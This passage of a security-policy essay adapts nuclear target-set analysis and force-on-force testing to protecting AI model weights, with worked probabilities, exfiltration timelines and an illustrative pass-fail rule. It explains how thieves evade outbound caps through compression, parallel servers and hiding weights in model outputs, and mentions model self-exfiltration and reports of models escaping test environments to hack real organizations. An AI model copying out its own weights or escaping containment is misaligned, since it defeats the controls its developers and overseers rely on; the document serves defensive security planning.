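The two Category I facilities licensed by the NRC must run their own exercises. Each shift must hold one at least every four months, and a third of these must be force-on-force. The regulation requires licensees to use the exercises to show that they can respond to attempts to steal strategic special nuclear material. The NRC must observe one force-on-force exercise each year, and the licensee must give it 60 days' notice. These requirements are much stricter than the 1980 guide, under which drills without mock attackers were an adequate test.

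The NRC's own force-on-force inspections at these facilities follow a separate, nonpublic procedure. The 2025 inspection was to include two exercises. Attackers in these inspections may attempt sabotage or theft, and the NRC's annual report does not identify which they attempted in 2025.

The NRC sorts violations at fuel facilities into four severity levels. Level I violations had or could have had serious consequences, level II significant consequences, and level III moderate consequences. Level IV violations are less serious but more than minor. In 2025 the NRC found three violations in six security inspections at the two facilities. All three were level IV and concerned access control, and none came from the force-on-force inspection.

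The public report combines exercise results from fuel facilities and power plants, but fuel facilities do not receive color ratings. If the NRC is right that all eight ineffective exercises from 2018 through 2025 were rated Green, they all happened at power plants. The exercises at the fuel facility in 2025 could still have been effective, marginal or canceled.

A record of no failures at the fuel facilities would be encouraging but not conclusive. Two sites, each with two exercises every three years, would have had only about ten exercises over those eight years, and some of these may have tested only defenses against sabotage.

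The public record does not specify the most important criterion, which is how far thieves must get before the guards lose. The NRC's published definition of a marginal exercise refers to target sets, which fit sabotage, and its definition of an ineffective one refers to how well the licensee carried out its protective strategy. It is also unclear whether losing an exercise would itself be a violation at a fuel facility, or at what severity level. If the NRC extends its new approach to exercise outcomes to these facilities, as King said its staff would try to do where appropriate, outsiders may lose access to even the combined totals.

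## What a target set would be for model weights

Stealing an AI model's weights leaves the originals in place, so a developer must prevent a thief from getting a *usable copy*, meaning a copy of the weights that the thief can run, along with any decryption key it needs. This applies whether the thief is a hacker, a foreign intelligence service or an employee.

Running a model also takes computing power and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND, a US research organization, treated both as low barriers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). It also judged that the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and that a thief who has the weights might infer it. A cautious analyst would assume that the thief already has both the computing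 power and the architecture, much as Varnado and Whitehead assumed the loss of nearly all equipment outside a reactor's protected area.

Few such losses are publicly documented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leak of a leading model, and possibly a second. Both can be true if a leak by someone with legitimate access doesn't count as theft, but such a leak, like a theft, gives other people usable copies.

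### What AI security frameworks use instead

As of early December 2026, no published AI security framework appears to use target sets or to call its assumed attacker a design basis threat (DBT). *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports that nuclear security experts and AI developers have had little contact. The meetings it describes were about how AI might help people attack nuclear sites, not about using nuclear security methods to protect AI.

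Some work comes close to defining a target set for model weights. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied nuclear regulation among other systems and sketched a rule that would require developers of the largest models to keep sophisticated state attackers from stealing weights. The rule specifies the outcome to prevent but not the combinations of failures that would lead to it. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, start with the losses a data center must avoid and then turn to threats and controls, the same order as in target set analysis.

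The nearest thing to a DBT for model weights is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit group that works with AI developers' security staff. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, far beyond the armed band in the NRC's rules. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that RAND defined in 2024, when it judged that nobody could yet reach it. Nevo has since proposed a national program to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

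RAND's security levels list protective measures against increasingly capable attackers. A developer can implement the measures on a list and still not know which combinations of two or three failures would let an attacker steal the weights. Developers' own commitments have been less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's aim of making theft "extremely difficult", first for non-state attackers and eventually for states, and criticizes the company's security thresholds for not being quantitative.

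### Six target sets for an invented lab

Suppose an AI lab runs one model on four servers, I1 to I4. Each server holds a complete, readable copy of the weights in its memory. The lab also keeps an encrypted copy in storage, S, and another in a backup, B, and one key, K, opens both. Let each letter stand for a thief obtaining that item. The fault tree is:

usable copy = I1 or I2 or I3 or I4 or (K and (S or B))

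Its minimal cut sets are the lab's target sets:

- {I1}
- {I2}
- {I3}
- {I4}
- {S, K}
- {B, K}

A thief with both encrypted files and no key can't run the model, and neither can a thief with only the key.

The rule for defenders is the same as at a reactor. They must hold at least one element of every set, which here means keeping it from the thief. Negating the tree gives their options:

weights safe = I1 and I2 and I3 and I4 and (K or (S and B))

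The lab's defenders can protect the weights by holding all four servers and either the key or both encrypted copies. At the invented reactor, guards could protect the core by holding only the backup, O. The lab's defenders can't rely on a single item in this way, because each server is a target set by itself and they must hold all four.

If a thief has a 10 percent chance of obtaining each of the seven items, independently of the others, the chance of obtaining a usable copy is about 35.6 percent. The chance of obtaining one from the servers alone is 34.4 percent. The lab would therefore gain very little from protecting its storage better until it had secured the servers.

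The list of sets is also easy to get wrong. In *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI in May 2025, a leader of the SL5 project said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. A readable copy on a laptop, L, adds the set {L}, which defenders do not protect by holding every server and the key. RAND warned that additional, less secure copies can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. Checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, can add sets too. Existing data center standards do not define weights and checkpoints as critical data, according to FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*.

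Shared access also creates target sets. If one administrator account can read the memory of all four servers, that account is a target set by itself, like the controller that ran both pumps at the reactor.

A reactor's target sets change when workers take equipment apart or modify the plant, which leaves records, but a researcher can add a target set to a lab by copying a weights file. RAND's second level therefore requires technical limits on copying or regular searches for stray copies. Its third level keeps weights in a few centrally managed places where employees cannot simply make another copy.

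### Why a spare copy helps the thief

A spare pump adds an element to an existing target set, because attackers have to destroy it too, whereas a spare readable copy of the weights creates a new target set, because a thief needs only one copy. The table shows the effect when each item has a 0.1 chance of being lost, independently of the others.

| Number of items | Chance of losing all of them | Chance of losing at least one |
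|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.65 |

Redundancy makes a reactor safer, but extra readable copies of model weights make theft more likely. If each pump or copy has an independent 0.1 probability of being lost, a reactor that needs any one of four pumps fails with a probability of 0.0001, because it must lose all four, while a lab with four readable copies fails with a probability of 0.34, because losing any one is enough. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) makes a milder claim, that hardware redundancy is less applicable to AI because AI systems are software.

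Shared weaknesses also have opposite effects in the two cases. If a single flaw exposes either all four items or none, both probabilities become 0.1, which is a thousand times higher than before for the reactor but lower than before for the lab. Reactor engineers therefore prefer backup equipment of different designs, but a lab that ran its model on four different kinds of server would give a thief four chances. Variety does help a lab when a thief has to defeat several protections to reach the same copy. For example, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, on network links between sites.

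Commercial pressure favors more copies. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that developers serving many customers have to spread a model across rented chips, shared data centers and distant locations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues for keeping weights in a small number of physical locations, mainly so that outsiders could monitor how a model is used. Doing so would also reduce the number of target sets.

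A lab still has good reason to keep backups, since an attacker may want to destroy the model instead of stealing it. To deprive the lab of its model for good, a saboteur must destroy one of two combinations:

- {I1, I2, I3, I4, K}
- {I1, I2, I3, I4, S, B}

These are the same combinations that defenders can protect to prevent theft. Each contains at least one item from every set that yields a usable copy, so a thief who gets none of its items cannot run the model, and neither can a lab that loses all of them to saboteurs.

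Encryption makes this conflict manageable, because a thief who steals an encrypted copy also needs the key to read it. In the invented lab, the encrypted backup raises the chance of theft by about 0.6 percentage points, whereas a fifth server with a readable copy would raise it by about 6.4 points.

### How to make the sets larger

Encryption changes the target set {S} to {S, K}, but only if the thief has to obtain the two separately. If someone saves the key with the backup, {B} becomes a target set by itself. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a system for running models on devices outside the data center, where an attacker can easily get the encrypted file. The system's protection depends on a key that only a secure part of the processor can read. The target set still includes both the file and the key, but the defenders can realistically protect only the key.

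Using different keys for S and B would slightly raise the invented lab's chance of losing an encrypted copy together with its key, from 1.9 to 1.99 percent, because the thief would have two keys to look for and either one would be enough if stolen with the copy it decrypts.

A partial loss also lasts longer than it does at a reactor. Workers can replace a wrecked pump, but a thief who has copied S can keep the file for years and wait for a chance to get the key. From then on, the target set {S, K} is effectively {K}. The lab can respond by encrypting its remaining copies under a new key and destroying every copy of the old one. This works if the thief does not already have the old key and nobody finds a way to break the encryption.

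Spare keys, like spare copies of the weights, have the drawback of adding target sets. A recovery key, R, would add {S, R} and {B, R}. RAND's fifth level accordingly rules out alternative ways of retrieving a key, so a lab that loses its only key can no longer decrypt its copies of the weights.

Splitting the key among several people is a compromise. If three holders each have a part and all three parts are necessary, {S, K} becomes {S, K1, K2, K3}. If any two parts are enough, {S, K} becomes three sets, each with S and two of the parts. The table assumes that a thief has a 0.1 chance of obtaining each part, and that each holder has a 0.1 chance of losing theirs.

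| Rule | Thief can open the copies | Lab is locked out |
|---|---|---|
| One undivided key | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Any two of three parts | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| All three parts | 0.001 | 0.271 |

The two-of-three rule protects against theft and accident better than a single key does, but it helps less if a computer puts the whole key together each time the lab needs the weights. A thief who controls that computer can get the key without approaching the holders. Thiergart and colleagues list split keys as one way to enforce joint approval of operations on the weights.

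None of this protects the servers, where the weights are readable. *Confidential computing* is meant to protect data while a computer is working on it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes its main parts as encrypted memory, restricted channels for data going in and out, and hardware that can prove which program is running. A thief who controls server I1 then also needs a way past the chip's protection, H, so the target set {I1} becomes {I1, H}. If all four servers use the same chip and the thief has a 10 percent chance of getting past its protection, the chance of losing the weights through the servers falls from 34 percent to 3.4 percent.

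RAND's experts agreed in 2024 that this would be a major improvement, though the technology was not yet ready for everyday use. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues still found serious gaps. The weights must be unencrypted inside the chip during computation, and manufacturers do not promise protection against someone with physical access. Current chips also cannot stop an attacker from combining individually harmless operations into one that leaks data. The draft standard therefore puts the servers in isolated "weight enclaves" that run only tested and approved software, and calls for chips that resist tampering.

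The lab also needs protected chips everywhere it uses the weights. *AI Security Priorities* stresses that fine-tuning and other work after the main training run need the same protection as serving the model to users. If the lab fine-tunes its model on an ordinary server, T, then {T} is a target set no matter how good the chips are elsewhere.

Two-person approval enlarges target sets that consist of a single insider. Suppose any of five administrators can export the weights, and each has a 1 percent chance of being willing to help a thief. The chance that at least one would help is about 5 percent. If every export needs two administrators, the chance that at least two would help is about 0.1 percent. These figures assume the administrators decide independently, but people who work together may not. An administrator may also approve requests out of habit, or a thief may control two administrators'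 accounts.

Approval rules protect only the routes that require approval, so an intruder who has already taken over a server can bypass them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore also require two authorized people to be present in the rooms that house the protected systems. They doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough to guard against foreign intelligence services.

### How much of a model counts as a copy

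Nuclear regulators set the formula quantity in grams, but gigabytes would be a poor measure of what a thief of model weights has gained. Suppose a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Rounding off its weights could shrink it to 250 gigabytes with little loss of ability, while a thief with 750 gigabytes of the original might be unable to run it at all. Size does matter for defense, and IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls weights uniquely defensible because files of a terabyte or more are impossible to memorize and hard to move unnoticed.

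A better threshold would be based on what the stolen copy can do. A lab could compress its own model or remove parts of it, let its engineers spend as much on repairs as the assumed attacker could afford, and then test the result for dangerous abilities. Any version that still scored above a chosen level would count as usable. The lab would need to repeat the tests, since better compression or repair methods would reduce the amount a thief has to take.

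Partial copies matter most when a model is too big for one server. Suppose I1 and I3 each hold the first half of the weights, and I2 and I4 each hold the second half. If half a model is useless, the four single-element sets become {I1, I2}, {I1, I4}, {I3, I2} and {I3, I4}. The pumps and power supplies at the invented reactor form the same pattern. The chance of losing the weights through the servers drops from 34 percent to 3.6 percent, as long as no single account or software flaw gives access to all four.

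Small losses can also add up, as when an employee carries out a few grams of uranium a day. RAND pointed out that a program revealing only one weight at a time is unsafe if someone can run it repeatedly. A lab should therefore apply its threshold to everything a thief could collect over the life of the model, not to each request separately.

An older model's target set may eventually come off the list. RAND saw no value in securing particular copies of a model's weights once the developer has released them to the public. If the weights stay private, one reasonable test for removing the target set is whether people can already download an equally capable model. Until they can, old backups need protection even if the lab no longer uses them.

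Mitch and colleagues would instead sort models by the computation used in training, with the strictest rules above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Training computation is easy to check but is an indirect measure of danger, and developers who find more efficient training methods could build a more dangerous model below that threshold. Thiergart and colleagues let each organization designate the models that need the highest protection, which gives a developer an incentive to designate few models.

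Target sets fit model weights much better than they fit training secrets, the methods that let a developer build a better model. Thiergart and colleagues count these secrets among the assets to protect, and a thief who learned them might not need the weights. But according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some can leak in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Nearly everyone who knew an important secret would be a target set with one element. A lab should protect these secrets under a separate objective, because no exercise could show that the lab had protected at least one element of every set.

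Competitors can also imitate a model by training their own on its outputs. RAND's 2024 report covered mimicry as well as theft, and Thiergart and colleagues list outputs among the assets to protect. If every imitation counted as a usable copy, serving a large customer could count as losing the model. It makes more sense to count only a reconstruction of the weights as a stolen copy, and to treat imitation as a separate loss with its own limits on how much output any one customer may collect. The capability tests for compressed copies could still help determine whether an imitation was good enough to be as dangerous as the original.

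## When stopping an attacker would count as a pass for model weights

A thief who takes over a server that holds readable weights must still get them out of the lab to have a usable copy, and staff can prevent the theft by cutting the connection in time. An exercise for weights therefore needs an adversary timeline, like the ones for pumps and vaults, that ends when enough data has left the lab for the thief to run the model.

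### From break-in to usable copy

The thief must gain access to the lab's network, reach a complete target set and send the data out. How long the break-in takes depends on the lab's defenses and the thief's skill, but anyone can calculate the last stage from the size of the data and the speed of the connection:

transfer time in seconds = (8 × size in bytes) ÷ (speed in bits per second)

The 8 converts bytes to bits. One terabyte (a trillion bytes) takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, to transfer out at 10 gigabits a second, and 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days, at 10 megabits a second.

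Suppose a thief targets server I1, which holds a terabyte of readable weights at the invented lab. The table combines the two transfer times with invented figures for the earlier stages. For each stage, the chance of detection is the chance that the lab gets an alarm as that stage begins.

| Stage | Time needed | Chance of detection | Time left at 10 gigabits a second | Time left at 10 megabits a second |
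|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain access to the network | 10 hours | 0.3 | 15.2 hours | 9.9 days |
| Take over server I1 | 5 hours | 0.4 | 5.2 hours | 9.5 days |
| Send out the weights | 13 minutes or 9.3 days | 0.9 | 13 minutes | 9.3 days |

Staff at this lab need four hours after an alarm to check it, trace the intruder and get permission to disconnect a server that customers are using. On the fast connection, an alarm at the start of the transfer comes far too late to stop it. Only the two earlier detectors count, so the probability of interruption is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.58. On the slow connection, all three detectors count, and the probability rises to 1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.96.

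Slowing the connection also moves the critical detection point from about an hour into the takeover of I1 to four hours before the end of a nine-day transfer. The slow connection comes after every detector on the timeline, where delay helps most.

### Caps on outbound data

A lab can slow the connection by capping how much data may leave the computers that hold its weights. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary versions of such limits, among more than 100 security controls. If an unusual amount of data starts to leave, its security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic expects eventually to set the limits so low that it would be very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed, even for attackers who had otherwise gained significant control of its systems.

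In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic still listed the limits among its notable controls and described its weights as several terabytes. It claimed only that the limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect. Neither description gives the transfer speed the limits allow or the staff's response time, so outsiders cannot work out how much time the limits would add. Anthropic also excluded some of the most dangerous thieves from the threats it claims to protect against at this level, namely state programs that target it specifically and insiders who can get access to systems that process weights.

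Capping how fast data can leave a data center gives defenders time to respond, while capping the total amount could prevent the theft even if nobody noticed the thief. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than that over its network, whatever method they used.

Both kinds of cap can restrict service to customers. A connection limited to 10 megabits a second can carry about 108 gigabytes a day, while developers that serve models to the public often send out hundreds of gigabytes a day, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. One remedy is to compress the answers, since text compresses much more than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further and suggests that the most capable models should only answer narrow questions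 from a weaker model, which would write the full text for the customer.

Another remedy is to check the data leaving the server. A thief who controls a server can hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers, for example by choosing between two equally natural words. This is a form of *steganography*. Rinberg and colleagues use the fact that a model's random choices are repeatable. If the lab fixes the starting number for those choices, a separate trusted machine can redo the calculation and check whether the server sent the words the model would have produced. Small differences between computing runs still let a thief hide some information. In a test on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent.

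For a terabyte model with about a terabyte of outgoing traffic a day, that would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200 days. A delay that long can be useful even without an alarm, because people may be able to download an equally capable model by then.

### How thieves get around a cap

The calculation for 10 megabits a second assumes that all the weights leave through one capped exit. If each of the invented lab's four servers has its own cap, a thief who controls all four can take a quarter of the weights from each and finish in 2.3 days instead of 9.3. Rinberg and colleagues describe an extreme case with 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. At 10 megabits a second per server, a terabyte would leave in 80 seconds. The lab therefore has to cap the total across all its exits.

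Compression reduces the other quantity in the calculation, the amount of data. Developers already shrink models to run them more cheaply, but a thief can shrink them much further, because the thief needs to rebuild the model only once and can use computing power to repair it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100.

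| What has to leave | At 10 gigabits a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte, uncompressed | 13 minutes | 9.3 days |
| 62.5 gigabytes, after 16-fold compression | 50 seconds | 14 hours |
| 10 gigabytes, after 100-fold compression | 8 seconds | 2.2 hours |

Staff who need four hours to respond could still stop a 14-hour transfer if the alarm came early, but not one that takes 2.2 hours. To make a transfer last four hours even with 100-fold compression, the lab would have to lower its cap to about 5.6 megabits a second. Compression also makes checking answers less effective. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that a transfer would take 200 days with such checks, but 16-fold compression would cut this to 12.5 days and 100-fold compression to two days.

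The evidence for the higher figures is thin. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to about 1.15 bits per parameter, which they count as 16-fold compression. After retraining, it scored 54.9 percent on a standard multiple-choice test, down from 56.5 percent for the original. A 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at roughly tenfold compression, though that model got much less retraining. For compression of 100-fold or more, they rely largely on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model match the originals, and they did not fully test what the rebuilt model can do. A lab would do better to run the experiment on its own model than to use any of these numbers.

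Still, even moderate compression can greatly help a thief who has to move slowly. Brown and colleagues model a thief who hides weights in the answers to as many as 200,000 fake accounts, with a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day. By their formula, stealing a 3.6-terabyte model that produces only text would take about 6,000 days without compression, and the thief would almost certainly fail. With 32-fold compression, the theft would take 188 days and succeed 83 percent of the time. If the model also produced one image a day for each account, the compressed theft would take under four days.

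A cap on network traffic can't stop a person from carrying out a storage drive, so Brown and colleagues exclude physical insiders from their model. A drive that records one gigabyte a second could copy the whole terabyte in 17 minutes. A lab that runs its model in several data centers also has to move the weights between them, probably faster than a cap meant to stop theft would allow, and an insider might use that legitimate route. The insider could also be the model itself. Anthropic lists "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies out its own weights, among the risks it assesses.

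A cap is also weak protection for an encryption key. The target set {S, K} consists of the encrypted copy in storage (S) and the key that opens it (K). A thief without the key cannot usefully compress the encrypted file, so copying it out takes the full 9.3 days. But a typical key is only 32 bytes long, so it can be sent out in far less than a second, and no practical cap could delay it. For this set, staff have to stop the thief before the file leaves or before the thief reaches the key.

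### Which nuclear criteria still work

Interrupting an attack works well as a pass criterion for model weights because disconnecting a lab's server is enough to prevent the theft, whereas guards at a nuclear plant must still win a fight after they interrupt an attack. The difficulty is more likely to be permission, since disconnecting a server may cut off paying customers over an alarm that could be false. An exercise should test whether the person on duty overnight has the authority to disconnect the server and would use it.

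Denial would be a stricter standard, under which the defenders would lose as soon as the thief controlled a server with readable weights. It is a sensible goal for designing a lab's defenses, and the only realistic one against someone who can carry the weights out on a portable drive. But it is too strict as a test of whether a theft succeeded, because it would count an intrusion as a theft even if staff ended it before any data left. An intruder may be able to use the model on the server, but only until staff disconnect the server.

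Containment works only while the weights remain under the lab's control, so the limits of that control need a careful definition. A copy that moves from a protected server to a researcher's laptop is still under the lab's control, but it creates another target set. A copy in the researcher's personal cloud account is outside the lab's control, even if the researcher meant no harm, because the lab can no longer prevent further copying.

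Recovering a stolen weights file would not count as a pass, because the thief may have made other copies. It would count only if the file is encrypted and the lab can destroy the key before the thief gets it.

A lab can try to trace where a stolen copy came from. Brown and colleagues added a hidden mark to one layer of a model's weights that records when and where the lab used that copy. The mark survived further training, but they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. Such a mark could partly serve the purpose that material accounting serves for uranium. It could reveal a theft even when nothing is missing, but only after someone found the stolen copy and examined its weights.

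### Why driving attackers off is a weak criterion

Attackers who are neutralized at a nuclear plant usually cannot try again. A remote attacker who loses a connection may lose only some accounts and a few weeks of work, and can try again from another country within hours.

AI is making further attempts cheap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what AI models can do in simulated networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over its hardest network without human help in every run they completed, even though the designers had not planted a way in. The network imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for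 the older GPT-6 Astra.

The conditions favored the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. The network's computers had automated protection, but no person or AI system was responding to alarms. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords. The models had to obtain an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, but did not have to copy out a large file.

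This was like an attack on a nuclear site with fences and sensors but no guards. It is good evidence about the early stages of the timeline, where 15.4 hours is close to the 15 hours in the invented example. But it doesn't show whether alert staff would have interrupted the attack, or whether a terabyte of data could have left unnoticed.

Suppose active defenders cut the chance of success to 1 percent per attempt. A hundred independent attempts at $168 each would cost $16,800 and have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because competent defenders fix whatever the last intruder used. That is a reason to judge defenders by whether they closed the route, and expelling one intruder is poor evidence that they did. A lab's exercise could test this with a second attempt a few weeks later, after staff believe they have removed the mock attackers from every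 account and machine.

### An illustrative rule

The following rule is only an illustration. Before the exercise, the organizers would specify the attackers' abilities and list the target sets. They would also use compression tests with the lab's own model to decide in advance the smallest amount of data that counts as a usable copy.

- **Pass:** no usable copy left the lab's control, and the records are good enough to establish this.
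- **Fail:** everything needed for a usable copy left the lab's control, by any route and from any target set, even if staff caught the attackers afterward.
- **Indeterminate:** the records are not good enough to establish whether a usable copy left.

The rule counts any complete target set, whether or not the organizers selected it beforehand. It also has to cover slow transfers, because few exercises can last nine days. If the exercise ends during a transfer that nobody has noticed, the referee should work out when the transfer would have finished and whether a later alarm would plausibly have stopped it. Otherwise a lab could pass by ending the exercise early.

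The mock attackers should send out a dummy file instead of real weights. Using a dummy matters most when an AI model plays the attacker, since several developers said their models escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations in the summer of 2026.

In the three invented cases below, the lab caps its total outbound traffic at 10 megabits a second. The smallest usable copy of readable weights is 62.5 gigabytes, which takes about 14 hours to send out at that rate.

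| What happens | What left the lab | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers start a transfer from server I1. An alarm sounds after two hours, and staff disconnect the server four hours later | 27 gigabytes, less than half of a usable copy | Pass |
| The scenario assumes that attackers already stole the encrypted backup, B. They now send out the key, K, and staff expel them ten minutes later | A complete target set | Fail |
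| Attackers control server I2 for 20 hours but only simulate the transfer. The lab has no traffic records for 15 of those hours | Up to 67.5 gigabytes | Indeterminate |

In the first case the staff did what the plan required, but a pass doesn't show the lasting loss of data. If the attackers keep the 27 gigabytes, a second intrusion needs only another 35.5, which takes 7.9 hours. If the staff again stop the transfer after six hours, that attempt fails too, but the attackers now have 54 gigabytes. A third intrusion needs less than two hours, so they finish before the alarm. The staff would pass twice and then fail, even though their performance hadn't worsened. Organizers should therefore record how much data left in each exercise and carry the total forward to the next.

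A lab could try to make stolen pieces useless by regularly rearranging the weights, without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen in different weeks do not fit together. Brown and colleagues tested a defense of this kind and found that a thief could easily work around it for a single layer, but that rebuilding a whole model was much harder. It would be rash for a lab to stop counting 27 gigabytes as stolen because it had since rearranged the weights.

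The staff in the second case fail, even though ten minutes is fast and they may have reacted very well. Guards at a nuclear plant also fail if they kill every attacker but only after the last pump has been destroyed.

The third case has no close equivalent at a nuclear plant, where a referee can usually see whether attackers reached a pump. An inspection of server I2 after the exercise would find the weights still in place even if attackers had copied them. A dummy file arriving at a receiving machine would have shown that the attackers got a copy out, but with the same gap in a real intrusion, the lab could not tell whether its model had been stolen.

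A cap makes missing records less damaging because it puts an upper limit on the loss, so it can partly substitute for an inventory. If the gap had been five hours, at most 22.5 gigabytes could have left over the network, and the lab would have passed even with no record of what the data was. This holds only if the device that enforces the cap is separate from the machines the attackers controlled.

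If the result of an exercise is indeterminate, the lab should improve its records and repeat the exercise. Otherwise, a lab that expected to fail might prefer bad records to a clear defeat. If the outcome of a real intrusion is indeterminate, it is safer to assume that a copy of the weights left the lab.

### The argument over a binary verdict

The illustrative rule is binary except when nobody can establish the facts. Theft of weights suits a binary verdict better than most security failures, because the loss is permanent and a thief with a usable copy gains nothing more by taking another. A June policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) treats unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". A clear outcome is also easy to count and hard to explain away. The NRC will find it harder to spot declining performance without its old labels.

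However, the NRC staff found that the labels encouraged plants to argue over scenarios and treat exercises as contests. Developers would have even more reason to do so, because a reported failure could lose them customers and show thieves which developer to target. There are also far fewer leading AI developers than nuclear plants, so even a total published without names might identify the one that failed. A binary verdict also doesn't show whether staff stopped a transfer with a day to spare or only a minute.

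Much of the NRC's trouble came from attaching automatic consequences to the pass-fail label, regardless of why the defenders lost. A regulator of AI developers could record whether a usable copy of the weights got out, how much time the defenders had to spare, and how much data was lost, then base any penalty on why the defense failed. A lab that lost to a new and ingenious attack would then have to fix the weakness, while one that had ignored a known gap could be fined. Developers would still dispute scenarios, but they would have less to gain from it.

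Nobody appears to have published a plan for government-run mock thefts of model weights. The closest US document may be voluntary guidance from October 2026 by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and a Commerce Department center. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance advises developers to have both people and AI systems attack their controls before relying on them, and to let independent outside auditors assess those controls. The guidance is about keeping AI agents inside their test environments, so it deals more with protecting outsiders from the model than with preventing theft of the weights. But many of the same controls on outgoing connections would also help protect the weights.

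CISA, a government agency, runs simulated cyberattacks on organizations with their permission. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) describes the lessons that CISA published in August from two of these attacks. Publishing lessons resembles the NRC's new emphasis on learning, since other organizations can use them without a public verdict on the organizations tested.

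For now, developers mostly decide for themselves how hard to test their defenses. OpenAI says it expanded testing of its security controls because it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own framework. According to Johnson, critics complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits and private research groups for outside safety and security testing, instead of established cybersecurity firms. An established firm would have more experience with intrusions, but if the developer chose it, paid it and approved its scenario, the arrangement would have much the same conflict of interest as Wackenhut's tests of its own guards.
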